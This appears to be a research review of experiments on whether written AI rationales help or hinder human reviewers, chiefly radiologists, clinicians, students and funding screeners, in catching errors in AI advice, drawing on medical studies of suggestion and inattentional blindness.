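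Direct comparisons of doctors with students suggest that doctors gain more from conscious thought. In *Conscious thought beats deliberation without attention in diagnostic decision-making* (2010), doctors and medical students diagnosed simple and complex cases under conditions that included a period of conscious thought and a period of distraction. The doctors did better on complex cases after conscious thought. The distraction condition tested a popular theory that people make better complex decisions when they stop attending to the problem and let the mind work unconsciously. Vadillo, Kostopoulou and Shanks (2015), in *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect*, pooled all the available medical studies of that theory, with both expert and novice clinicians, and found no significant benefit from distraction.

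Intuition is usually much faster than unconscious thought, so one can reject unconscious thought and still accept intuition. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* cites experiments in which radiologists saw medical images for a fifth of a second, too briefly to go through a list of features, and detected abnormalities with about 70% accuracy. Asking radiologists for their first impression before any analysis would preserve this information, and the analysis could then correct some of the errors.

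There is less evidence on reflection in visual specialties. Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, point out that the earlier gains came from internal medicine and general practice, where doctors can reason about symptoms and test results in words. They tested the method in dermatology, but their participants were sixth-year medical students, who had not yet built up the visual experience that deliberation might disturb.

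### When deliberation might hurt

*When should I trust my gut?* (2012) provides the best evidence that analysis can be a poor substitute for expert intuition. It reports two laboratory studies, one on basketball and the other on telling real designer handbags from fakes, a task close to fault-finding. The researchers chose these tasks because people can't easily break them down into parts. In both studies, intuition became more effective relative to analysis as expertise increased. This suggests that replacing intuition with analysis does the most harm when reviewers are highly expert, and these are the reviewers an organisation would most like to have. The result is relative, so it doesn't mean that experts should always go with their first impression.

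The wine and fencing studies suggest a different pattern, in which the greatest harm is to people with intermediate expertise. *Deliberation versus intuition*, which concerns judgements of art, makes the same prediction about deliberating that Melcher and Schooler made about describing. People with plenty of experience but modest formal knowledge should judge worse when they deliberate, because they can't identify the reasons for their own preferences, while experts should do well either way. The handbag study may not contradict this, because someone who has owned and handled many designer bags but never studied how to authenticate them would count as an expert there and as an intermediate in *Deliberation versus intuition*.

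The evidence gives little reason to think that deliberation generally makes experts worse. It tends to help when they can calculate, search for missing findings or compare diagnoses. It is more likely to harm their judgment when they have to rely on an overall look or feel, and when they have to replace that impression with an analysis instead of adding one to it.

### From remembering to noticing

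Most experiments on the effects of describing something tested people's memory of it, but a reviewer usually still has the case on the screen. The closest test that didn't rely on memory comes from Tyler and colleagues, who had 102 students judge whether two photographs, both in view, showed the same person. Between two rounds of this task, the students worked in pairs. Each student saw only one face, and the partners talked to decide whether the two faces matched. Their accuracy when comparing photographs by eye fell from 0.83 before the conversations to 0.81 after, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The drop was small, and no group did both rounds without the conversations, so tiredness may explain it.

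When two photographs showed the same person, pairs who could only talk were right 87% of the time, about as often as people who could see both. When the photographs showed different people, these pairs noticed 58% of the time, compared with 77% for people who could see both. A description of one face often fitted the other well enough to hide the difference. If answering "different" counts as a flag, these averages give a d' of about 1.3 for talking and 1.8 for looking.

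Those students could at least ask each other questions, and in the other experiments that asked for descriptions, people chose their own words. Unlike a reviewer who reads a rationale, someone who describes a wine badly is still working from their own impression of it.

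## Experiments that give clinicians a description or a diagnosis

Between 1992 and 2004, researchers at McMaster University in Canada ran a series of experiments in which they gave doctors and students someone else's description or diagnosis of a patient and measured what the participants then saw. The experiments predate AI rationales, but they are closer to human oversight of AI than experiments in which people describe a face or a wine themselves.

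Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman (2004), in *Using Comprehensive Feature Lists to Bias Medical Diagnosis*, noted that clinicians usually report fewer features of a case than they later agree are present. The researchers wrote complete, accurate descriptions of photographs from dermatology and internal medicine. Clinicians with varying levels of expertise diagnosed each case first from the description alone and later from the photograph. The experienced clinicians were less accurate with the photographs than a group that had started with the photographs.

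This study supports the suppression claim more directly than any other older study. What the clinicians read was true, so misplaced trust in a false statement can't explain the harm. But the clinicians had also committed themselves to a diagnosis before they saw the patient. Someone who has settled on eczema after reading a list may look at the photograph for signs of eczema, and a shorter list might have had the same effect. The experiment was harsher than most review of AI output, because a radiologist whose AI tool answers "no bleed" and gives five reasons can look at the scan straight away and doesn't have to diagnose from the reasons alone.

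### A full list and a single feature

Two of the same researchers had earlier found that descriptions help. Brooks, LeBlanc and Norman (2000), in *On the Difficulty of Noticing Obvious Features in Patient Appearance*, showed medical students and experts pictures of patients from the shoulders up. In every picture, an important feature of the illness was visible. Textbooks had supplied 75% of the pictures, and they presumably choose ones where the feature is easy to see, but participants still found the features hard to notice. When the researchers described the features in words, diagnostic accuracy rose by about 20%, among experts as well as students.

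The results probably differ in part because the studies selected features differently. Brooks and colleagues pointed out the features that mattered most, while Kulatunga-Moruzi and colleagues listed far more than a physician normally would. A physician's short account omits some features partly because the physician has judged them unimportant. A complete list includes them anyway, and might give ordinary dry skin the same weight as the telling edge of a lesion.

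A list can also name every feature and still omit what the expert recognises. *The Role Of Familiarity Of Context And Features In A Medical Diagnosis* (Young, 2009) distinguishes a feature as a diagnostic rule names it from the same feature as it appears in one patient. For example, the rule mentions crushing chest pain, but the patient says his chest feels squashed in a vise. A "polygonal papule" (a small raised spot with straight edges) looks different on each person's skin, and its particular look can be a clue to the diagnosis. In the 2000 study, the photograph showed the look, so the words only had to draw attention to it. The clinicians who began with a list had to imagine the look and may have imagined the wrong one.

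Wording can affect how much weight people give a feature, even after they have noticed it. Young used written cases to teach novices simplified rules for psychiatric diagnoses, then gave them new cases that each supported two diagnoses. The novices favoured the diagnosis whose symptoms were described in familiar wording over the one whose equally valid symptoms were described in new wording. Even participants who could reliably identify the relevant symptoms did this, and the effect lasted at least a day. Reviewers might likewise give more weight to an AI tool that uses phrases they are used to, though experienced reviewers may be less easily swayed.

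The 20% gain also depended on researchers who knew what was wrong with each patient and used that knowledge to choose the feature. A tool that has overlooked a bleed can't point it out, so reviewers will mostly lack a well-chosen description when the tool is wrong, which is when they need one most.

### Seeing what the diagnosis predicts

A suggested diagnosis can change what people see, even without an explanation. When Brooks and colleagues suggested the correct diagnosis, both experts and students reported seeing more of the key features. The researchers attribute this to greater sensitivity to the features rather than a looser criterion for reporting them.

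In *Limiting the playing field*, LeBlanc, Dore and colleagues (2004) taught beginners to make ten diagnoses from an electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. The students then listed every feature they could see in new tracings, each presented with either the correct diagnosis or a plausible alternative. The suggested diagnosis strongly influenced which features they reported. LeBlanc and colleagues told some students that only three named diagnoses were possible, hoping that keeping the alternatives in mind would weaken this influence, but it made no difference. Reminding a reviewer of specific alternatives to the AI's answer may be equally ineffective, although experts know far more about the alternatives than these students did.

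Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1992), in *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology*, ran a similar test with four leading specialists in children's chest X-rays. The films were of children with bronchiolitis, a viral infection of the small airways, or healthy lungs. Each film came with a one-line history, either "fever, cough, and tachypnea" (rapid breathing) or "preoperative screen in a well child". For 26 hard-to-read films, the researchers gave two specialists one history and two the other, regardless of whether the child had bronchiolitis. The specialists rated how likely bronchiolitis was and checked the film for five signs of it. The table shows how often they reported a sign on these films.

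| | Told the child was ill | Told the child was well |
|---|---|---|
| Films of children with bronchiolitis | 32% | 34% |
| Films of healthy children | 28% | 14% |

When the specialists believed a healthy child was ill, they reported signs of disease about twice as often. The closest match to a mistaken "no bleed" is the top right cell, where the history falsely said that a sick child was well. There the specialists reported as many signs as before, which counts against the suppression claim. But this result rests on only 12 films, and another count in the same paper gives the claim some support. For the sick children, the specialists reported an average of 1.79 signs per film with the illness history and 1.50 with the false reassurance, a difference that could easily be chance. Norman and colleagues could not determine whether the histories had changed the specialists' sensitivity or only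 added evidence for one answer.

Another experiment in the paper bears on how much protection a reviewer gets from checking a rationale step by step. Three specialists read 50 films twice, a week apart, with no history and no request for a diagnosis. In 16 of the 150 pairs of readings, a specialist changed their mind about all five signs. If they had judged each sign separately, with changes in either direction equally likely, the chance that all five would change in the same direction is

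2 × (½)⁵ = 1/16

so this should have happened about once. It happened 14 times. The specialists had apparently formed an overall impression of each film and settled the doubtful signs to match.

A radiologist who confirms five steps in a rationale may therefore be doing closer to one independent check than five. If the verdict "no bleed" has already influenced how the radiologist sees the scan, it can also influence whether the fluid spaces look symmetrical and the midline looks straight. The radiologist will then find that each step agrees with the verdict partly because they had already read it.

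### Why true suggestions hide the problem

Most of the earlier studies that Norman and colleagues review found that a relevant history or tentative diagnosis helped radiologists catch more abnormalities, sometimes with a few more false alarms. In all of those studies, the history agreed with the final diagnosis. Norman and colleagues point out that histories are usually valid in ordinary practice, so it can be reasonable to let them influence a reading.

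The same reasoning applies to an accurate AI tool, but overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well people catch its failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool is right in 95% of cases. Its advice raises reviewers' accuracy by 10 percentage points when it is right and lowers it by 40 points when it is wrong. The average change is

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 40 = +7.5 points

A hospital that looked only at this average would not discover that its reviewers had become much worse at catching the tool's mistakes.

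Accuracy can fall sharply on misleading cases, even among experienced doctors. *Misleading one detail* surveyed 51 attending doctors in internal medicine, who each diagnosed ten written cases containing a single misleading detail. It reports wrong diagnoses in 90% of cases, compared with 30% when the researchers left the detail out. Warning the doctors that some information might be misleading did not help. The researchers wrote these cases to mislead, so the 90% isn't an estimate of how often doctors go wrong in practice. The doctors also had no patient or scan to check the detail against.

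### Whether the image comes first

Norman and colleagues write that radiologists regularly have to decide whether to read the referring doctor's note before they look at the film. If they read it first, they know where to look but can no longer form an impression without it. Information learned after the first look can still be useful. In earlier research cited by the paper, radiologists who had found a tumour went back to an older film that had passed as normal and could now see the tumour's beginnings.

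In the feature-list experiment, experienced clinicians who began with the photographs were more accurate, which suggests that looking first helps. But the groups differed in more than order, because one began with a full look at the patient while the other began with a list of features and made a diagnosis from it. The X-ray experiment doesn't settle whether order matters either, because the history came attached to the film's envelope. A better test would give comparable experts the same description before or after the image, without making them diagnose from the description alone, and would include some descriptions that omit the telling feature.

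### Objects nobody was looking for

Radiologists can also miss a large object when their task is to look for something else. In a 2013 experiment by Drew, Vo and Wolfe, 24 radiologists searched five sets of CT images for lung nodules, which are small abnormal growths. The last set contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of the 24 missed it. More than half of those who missed it had looked straight at it. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews this and 13 other papers on inattentional blindness, the failure to notice a visible but unexpected object while attending to something else.

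Radiologists also miss medically significant findings. In another study in the review, 50 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, and the last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three did not report the mass, and 15 did not report the lymph nodes. Years of experience did not predict who noticed these abnormalities.

Naming a target makes it easier to find. Hults and colleagues cite a study of MRI scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists who knew which kind of lesion to look for found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients. Every patient had a lesion, so the study can't show whether knowing what to look for also led to false alarms.

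It is less clear that naming one target makes other things harder to find. Everyone in the gorilla experiment was looking for nodules, so nobody knows how many radiologists would have noticed the gorilla during a general reading. One study varied the target by telling radiologists that patients would donate either a liver or a kidney. The radiologists searched the relevant organ more thoroughly but detected no more abnormalities in it than in the other organ. Directing attention therefore doesn't always change what people detect, which weakens the case that a rationale does harm merely by drawing attention to the features it names.

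Studies of surgery come closer to testing the effect of added help. In one, surgeons and trainees steered a camera to a target inside a model cadaver, some with outlines of the arteries and nerves drawn over the view. The outlines were correct and made steering more accurate. But only one of the 15 people with outlines noticed either a stray screw or a misplaced optic nerve, compared with 12 of the 17 without them.

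A later experiment found no such harm when surgeons only watched a video. About a quarter noticed a swab at the edge of the picture, with or without an overlay. Workload made more difference. Only 3 of 39 surgeons noticed the swab while counting instrument movements, compared with 16 of 34 who had nothing to count. The harm may come from the effort of using an aid. If so, a long rationale that needs close reading would be riskier than one a reviewer can take in at a glance.

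None of this applies directly to people who check AI output. Hults and colleagues reserve the term inattentional blindness for objects that people have no reason to expect and that their task doesn't require them to find. A reviewer whose job is to catch anything wrong expects errors, so misses are better described as failures to divide attention well. Tests of attention and memory predict how well people divide their attention, but they barely predict who will notice a gorilla. Choosing suitable reviewers may therefore work better than the gorilla experiment suggests.

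### What experience changes

Experience gave little protection against a misleading history. Norman and colleagues repeated the X-ray experiment with four first-year residents with about eight months of radiology training. The specialists were better at reading the clear-cut films, but the histories influenced both groups similarly on the difficult ones. With only four people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

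Experts can miss more than novices if the unexpected thing resembles something they have learned to ignore. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, asked 40 fingerprint analysts and 40 novices to decide whether pairs of prints matched. For half of each group, one print in the final pair had a large gorilla blended into it as thickened ridges. Two of the 20 analysts noticed the gorilla, compared with nine of the 20 novices, although the analysts spent about twice as long on the prints. For the other half, the gorilla was small and at the edge of the print. Six analysts and four novices noticed it, a difference that could be due to chance.

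The analysts made the correct matching decision 93% of the time, compared with 69% for the novices. Ridges often look thicker because a finger pressed harder, so analysts learn to ignore this variation. Robson and Tangen regard the missed gorilla as a sign of expertise. However, the difference between the groups in noticing the gorilla depends on counting people who mentioned it only when the researchers asked afterwards. When only unprompted mentions were counted, the difference was not significant.

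Police officers show the opposite pattern with an object that matters to their work. In a simulated traffic stop that Hults and colleagues describe, a third of experienced officers failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, compared with 58% of trainees. With experience, people seem to get better at noticing what their field has taught them to care about and more likely to overlook what it has taught them to discount. An AI tool's failures could be of either kind. A radiologist may be quick to see a faint bleed that the tool missed, but slow to question a slight blur that has always meant the patient moved, especially when the first step of the rationale is a statement that the image quality is adequate.

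## Experiments with AI rationales and non-specialist readers

Most experiments on written AI rationales have used online workers and students. These experiments can show which errors people overlook in a rationale and whether people accept more wrong answers when given reasons, but not whether a rationale suppresses expert intuition, because the participants lack long practice in making such judgements.

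### Which errors readers miss

*Critical or Compliant?* asked 800 online workers to judge one case each. The worker saw a picture and a short text describing a social situation, an AI model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the model's reasons. The researchers left some of the explanations sound and planted one flaw in each of the others. The flaw was a missing premise or step that was important to the reasoning, a contradiction within the reasoning, or an invented detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the text. Each worker first had to say whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

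| Reasoning | Workers who flagged an error | d' | Trust in the model (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | – | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.7 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.5 | 2.33 |
| Invention | 66.3% | 1.4 | 2.22 |

The d' values are a calculation that treats the 15.5% of workers who flagged sound reasoning as the false alarm rate.

Workers missed about six omissions in ten. A reader can catch a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and an invention by comparing a sentence with the picture. To catch an omission, the reader has to think of something that isn't there, much as the radiologist has to expect a groove before noticing its absence. Workers may also have missed omissions more often than other flaws partly because people can reasonably disagree about which premises a moral argument needs. But omissions also matter more in practice, because they were the most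 common flaw in the unedited reasoning of six models the researchers examined, and AI models that tried to find the planted flaws missed omissions most often too.

Confident phrases in the reasons, such as "without doubt", also lowered the odds that a worker would flag an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording, while workers' agreement with the verdict and trust in the model barely changed. This figure combines sound and flawed reasoning, so confident wording may have made workers less willing to flag anything rather than worse at telling good reasoning from bad.

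Because the study had no verdict-only group, the missed omissions don't show that reasons suppressed anything.

People can detect errors far better when every error is visible on the page. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* tested how well 50 people recruited in university classes could find planted errors in reasoning about arithmetic, logic and factual questions, laid out in six formats. With plain step-by-step text, they identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time and wrongly flagged 7.7% of sound examples. With a format that states a plan and then carries it out, they identified the faulty step only 57.1% of the time and wrongly flagged 19.2% of sound examples. A format that splits the problem into smaller ones led them to find errors 90.5% of the time, but it also produced the most false alarms, at 20.8%.

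The planted errors were all miscalculations or false premises. "Missing reasoning step" was offered as an answer but was never the correct one, so the high detection rates don't measure how well readers catch omissions. The false alarm rates are also uncertain, because each person judged only one example in each format and some of those examples were flawed. The rates of 7.7% and 20.8% correspond to roughly two and five readers.

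The participants' preferences poorly predicted what helped them. They most often chose the plan format as best overall and the split-up format as best for evaluating reasoning critically.

### Wrong answers with and without reasons

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared people who saw an AI's reasons with people who saw only its answer. They recruited high school graduates and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem themselves. Each person judged eight AI answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

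Five groups of 25 people took part. One saw only the answer. Another also saw the full reasoning trace, the raw text that the model produced before answering, and a third saw a summary of that trace. The last two groups saw explanations that a second model wrote afterwards, one giving reasons for the answer and the other giving reasons for and against it.

Palod and colleagues report precision, which here means the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall, the share of right answers that people accepted. Because half of the answers were wrong, these two figures determine how many wrong answers people accepted:

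share of wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

For the answer alone, this is 0.609 × 0.467 ÷ 0.533, or about 53%. The last three columns of the table are calculated the same way, with an accepted wrong answer counted as a miss and a rejected right answer as a false alarm. The paper also directly reports the shares of wrong answers that were accepted, and these differ from the calculated shares by less than 1.5 percentage points.

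| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Full trace | 76% | 55% | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Reasons for | 75% | 58% | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Reasons for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

People who read the full trace accepted about 15 more right answers in every hundred and only about two more wrong ones. Their d', which measures the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, was as high as that of people who read both sides, and so was their overall accuracy, at 60.4%. These results are less alarming than the abstract, which describes traces and one-sided explanations as "persuasive but not informative" and states that only two-sided explanations improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

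People who read a trace or one-sided reasons wanted more evidence before rejecting an answer than people who saw the answer alone, but people who read reasons for and against it did not. If this holds up, two-sided explanations help about as much as a trace without making readers more reluctant to reject an answer, which would be valuable where missing a failure is much worse than raising a false alarm.

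These results may not hold up. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so two groups could easily differ by 10 percentage points or more by chance. Chance could therefore explain both the apparent benefit of two-sided reasons and the apparent harm of one-sided ones. People who read the traces accepted more right answers, but the difference was only slightly larger than chance would readily produce.

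One comparison is more consistent with the claim that explanations suppress sound knowledge. When participants said they immediately knew the answer to a problem, they had to give it before seeing the AI's. Those who then saw only the AI's answer judged it correctly 80.0% of the time, compared with 63.6% for those who also saw the trace and 61.5% for those who also saw reasons for and against. However, those who saw the summary did almost as well (79.2%) as those who saw only the answer, and the figures cover only the minority of problems that people thought they knew. The participants also only believed that they knew the answers to exam questions, which is very different from having expertise.

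Two-sided reasons seemed to help most when people thought they could solve a problem given more time. In those cases, accuracy was 64.0% with two-sided reasons and 47.4% with the answer alone. Perhaps these readers can judge an objection even if they would not have thought of it themselves. This might also explain why a list of alternative diagnoses did not help LeBlanc's students read electrocardiograms, since the list included no arguments.

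People were right less often when they found the AI's explanation helpful. When they said that a trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and were right in 55.8% of cases. When they said it had not helped, they accepted only 35.6% of answers and were right in 66.7% of cases. Confusing traces may often have accompanied wrong answers, and these readers benefited from being more willing to reject an answer when its trace confused them.

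### A task on which reasons helped

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, April 2026) found a clear benefit from AI rationales. The researchers gave 80 university students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI answered six correctly and four incorrectly. The researchers counted a recovery when the AI was wrong and the student chose the correct answer, which is harder than flagging a mistake.

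| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| AI-written reasons | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert-written reasons | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The students who saw AI-written reasons followed good advice more often and bad advice less often. A general increase in trust would have made them follow both more often. They were also the only group to exceed the AI's accuracy of 60%.

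This is the best evidence in this group of experiments against a general suppressing effect of rationales, though it has weaknesses. Each group had only 20 students, so the recovery rates represent 38 and 22 successes out of 80. All the students saw the same four wrong answers, and one or two rationales with obvious mistakes could explain much of the difference. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, which is probably a mistake and leaves the statistical strength of the recovery result unclear. Even with rationales, the students failed to recover from more than half of the AI's errors.

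The same researchers got a different result when they gave 100 students visual puzzles, in which they had to choose the missing panel in a grid of shapes that followed hidden rules. Students without AI help solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and the four groups with help solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding reasons, heatmaps or probabilities to the AI's answer produced no significant further gain. Students who read AI-written reasons recovered from only 16.2% of the AI's errors, the lowest rate of any group, while those who saw probabilities recovered from 37.5%. The differences in recovery narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). The groups also saw answers from different AI models, so some may have faced errors that were easier to spot.

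Another of their studies separated the effect of the AI's answer from the effect of its explanation by showing them one after the other. Twenty-seven students first solved a visual puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation, which was either written reasons or a heatmap. They could change their own answer at each stage. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence stayed at about 3.6 out of 5 after the AI's answer, then rose to 3.8 after the explanation.

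The students were therefore more confident but no more accurate. But the explanations didn't make them worse at resisting bad advice. On puzzles where students had first disagreed with a wrong AI answer, their accuracy was 33.7% both before and after the explanation. With so few students, the study could have missed a moderate harm or benefit.

Students' initial confidence mattered more. When the AI's answer differed from theirs, the least confident students switched to it 81.8% of the time, and the most confident 35.9%. If reviewers behave the same way, confident ones would tend to keep their own answers whether or not their confidence is well founded.

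### The cost of checking

The leading account of these mixed results comes from research done before models routinely showed their reasoning. Most of those studies tested explanations that weighted or highlighted features of a case. Several found that people accepted more wrong predictions with such explanations than with predictions alone, according to Chen, Liao and colleagues' 2023 survey of earlier work. Researchers often attributed this to a general human reluctance to think hard.

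Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued instead that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. An explanation should reduce overreliance only if it makes checking a good deal easier than doing the task without it. In a simplified form, checking is worthwhile when

chance that the AI is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × value of avoiding the error > effort of checking

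Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies with 731 online workers, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, usually with 80% accuracy. Some workers saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's route, either as a coloured line on the maze or as written directions ("left, left, up, right"). Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

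The line and the directions contained the same information, but following the directions took about as much work as solving the maze, and they did not reduce overreliance at any level of difficulty. The line reduced it only in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide and very tedious to solve by eye. When the researchers made the line change colour where it crossed a wall, overreliance fell to zero. Only 15 people saw that version, but the result suggests that people seldom go along with an AI when its error is obvious.

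Higher stakes also led workers to accept fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus for a correct answer was 50 cents. With one suggestion in five wrong, a check that always works is worth 10 cents to a worker who earns that bonus, but only a fifth of a cent to one who earns 1 cent.

The written directions are the closest of these explanations to a rationale. Workers who saw them accepted about as many wrong suggestions as workers who saw no explanation, which counts against the idea that any series of steps makes people more likely to agree with an AI. But the directions were only a list of turns, with no argument and less fluency than a modern rationale.

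The account fits much of the newer evidence. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a student who doubts a step can reread one sentence of the question. The exam problems that Palod and colleagues used can't be checked this way, because checking a step in a physics solution requires physics that the participants mostly lacked. In a visual puzzle, a reader has to compare a written claim about shapes with the picture, which may take as long as looking for the rule directly. When a rationale leaves something out, the reader has no sentence to check.

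It is harder to reconcile with *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which compared two ways of presenting the same AI reasons. The 204 online participants answered 15 puzzles, read the AI's reasoning, and could then change their answers. For five puzzles, the reasoning led to a wrong answer. About half of the participants read the reasoning as ordinary text, while the rest saw a diagram that linked each conclusion to the points supporting it and the objections against it.

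On verbal puzzles, people with the diagram were 14 percentage points less likely to follow wrong reasoning. The difference was 20 points on hard verbal puzzles, and there was no benefit on easy ones. On visual puzzles, people with the diagram were 23 points less likely to correct a wrong answer and 19 points more likely to reject sound reasoning. Wang and colleagues suggest that a diagram of an argument matches the structure of a verbal puzzle but not that of a picture.

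That is consistent with the diagram reducing the effort of checking, except that people who had it reported more effort on both verbal and visual puzzles. They were less satisfied with it on verbal puzzles, where it helped them, and found it more engaging and helpful on visual puzzles, where it made their decisions worse. The diagram may have made errors easier to find once people did the work, without reducing the work itself. An organisation that chooses a format by asking its reviewers which one they prefer could easily pick the wrong one.

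How much effort a check takes also depends on the reader. In an exploratory analysis, diagrams on verbal puzzles mainly helped people who said they enjoy thinking hard. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) found a similar difference among AI models judging each other's answers. Weaker models accepted more wrong answers once they saw the reasoning, while stronger ones could sometimes use it to find mistakes. By the same logic, a specialist, who can check many steps at a glance, should get more out of a rationale than these participants did.

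However, the maze studies favoured explanations by making errors easier to find than they are in real rationales. Every wrong suggestion came with a route that visibly broke the rules, so anyone who checked the route would find the error. In the simplified formula, the chance that a check reveals the error was therefore close to one. If an AI tool has overlooked a bleed and all five of its written steps are true, that chance is close to zero, however easy the steps are to read.

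In an interview for Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos said that developers had few techniques that made checking an AI's answer much easier than doing the task, and she suggested building more.

### Reading a trace of a hundred steps

Longer reasoning traces are even harder to check. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users of reasoning models to find the errors in a long trace. The users complained that it was repetitive and had no summary. Several couldn't connect conclusions to their premises because the model kept revising what it had written earlier.

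The researchers then built ReasonDiag, a tool that splits a trace into sentences, marks the ones that look wrong and draws lines from each step to the steps it depends on. One tester, a mathematics student, used it on a 97-step calculation. She started from the final answer, followed the red lines backwards and found the step where the model had borrowed from the thousands column without reducing the digit there. If she had read from the top, she would have had to check dozens of correct steps first.

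Another tester found an omission in the model's reasoning about how many at-bats a particular baseball player had in 1977. The model first had to work out who the player was. The tester noticed a group of steps that the tool ranked as important but that had no link to the final answer. In those steps, the model had collected facts about one candidate and then dropped him without making the comparison. A map of the steps can show this kind of omission because the abandoned steps are still in the trace, but it can't show a candidate the model never considered.

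Sixteen testers gave the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, but no group did the same work with plain text, so the ratings don't show that it helped. The results for diagrams and plan formats are another reason to be somewhat suspicious of high ratings. The automatic marking is also unreliable. In a test on 13 traces, it caught about 80% of the faulty sentences, but about 70% of the sentences it marked were fine. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues accept this trade-off because a missed error would send the user back to searching the whole trace. But a user who finds that most marks are false may start to ignore them.

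## Experiments with AI rationales and working professionals

An AI's rationale might mislead professionals less than students, because professionals can dispute claims that students would have to take on trust. But professionals also lose more by deferring to the AI, because their own judgement is better. Since 2024, researchers have compared rationales with verdict-only advice in experiments on funding proposals, skin diseases and chest X-rays.

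### Screening funding proposals

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues ran their field experiment at MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that supports social ventures. In 2024 it received 531 proposals for a competition on fair access to health care. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, the first draft of their paper, reports that they picked 48 proposals at random and had GPT-4 judge each one against MIT Solve's five screening criteria. Three criteria were factual, such as whether the product had reached the prototype stage. The other two called for judgement: whether the application was complete and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. MIT Solve's regular screeners said they relied on opinion or gut instinct for these two.

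The 228 evaluators had two and a half minutes for each proposal. Each worked under two of the three conditions (no AI, recommendation only, or recommendation with a rationale). A rationale was about 200 words long, so reading one could take most of a minute. Over 3,002 decisions, evaluators who saw only GPT-4's recommendation agreed with it 73% of the time, and those who also saw the rationale agreed 75% of the time. Without AI, evaluators' decisions matched GPT-4's 54% of the time.

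That overall difference is small, but a larger one appears when the recommendations are separated by kind. The table gives the rate of agreement for each kind, calculated from the draft's regression results.

| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Verdict only | Verdict and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Reject on factual criteria | 59.3% | 82.2% | 78.9% |
| Reject on judgement criteria | 23.7% | 44.0% | 55.5% |

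The rationale made a clear difference only on the criteria that screeners normally decide by gut instinct, where it raised agreement by 11.5 percentage points over the verdict alone (p = 0.006). This is the pattern we would expect if AI explanations suppress expert intuition.

Experts did not appear less prone to this effect than other evaluators. However, Lane and colleagues counted anyone affiliated with MIT Solve as an expert, which included 20 staff members and 52 reviewers and other affiliates. The remaining 156 evaluators were 113 business undergraduates and 43 students and recent graduates from a leadership programme. Some coverage of the research describes all 228 as experienced evaluators, which is wrong for about two thirds of them.

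Mouse tracking showed that when GPT-4 recommended rejecting a proposal on factual grounds and gave its reasons, evaluators who clicked more were more likely to pass it anyway. Compared with the pattern among people without AI, making about 2.7 times as many clicks was associated with 33% higher odds of passing the proposal. The draft presents this as early evidence that people who engage closely with an AI's reasons scrutinise them more. But it also suggests that evaluators may have clicked more because they already disagreed and were looking for grounds to override the recommendation. The link appeared only for factual criteria, where a few more clicks can turn up a decisive fact. More overrides also aren't necessarily better, because an override can be a mistake.

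### Compliance and quality

In 2024, Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*, a summary of the paper's first draft, described recommendations with rationales as particularly effective because the reasons added credibility and evaluators followed the recommendations more. Whether evaluators chose better proposals is a separate question, and the answer has changed between versions of the paper.

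The first draft used ratings by external judges and found that evaluators who saw only the recommendation selected better proposals than those who also saw a rationale or those who had no AI. The 2025 abstract by Lane and colleagues instead reports that both groups with AI did better than unaided evaluators, and that rationales added no benefit. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes a newer version, in which recommendations improved decisions only when they came without rationales. The accounts therefore conflict on whether evaluators with rationales did better than those without AI, but none found that adding a rationale helped.

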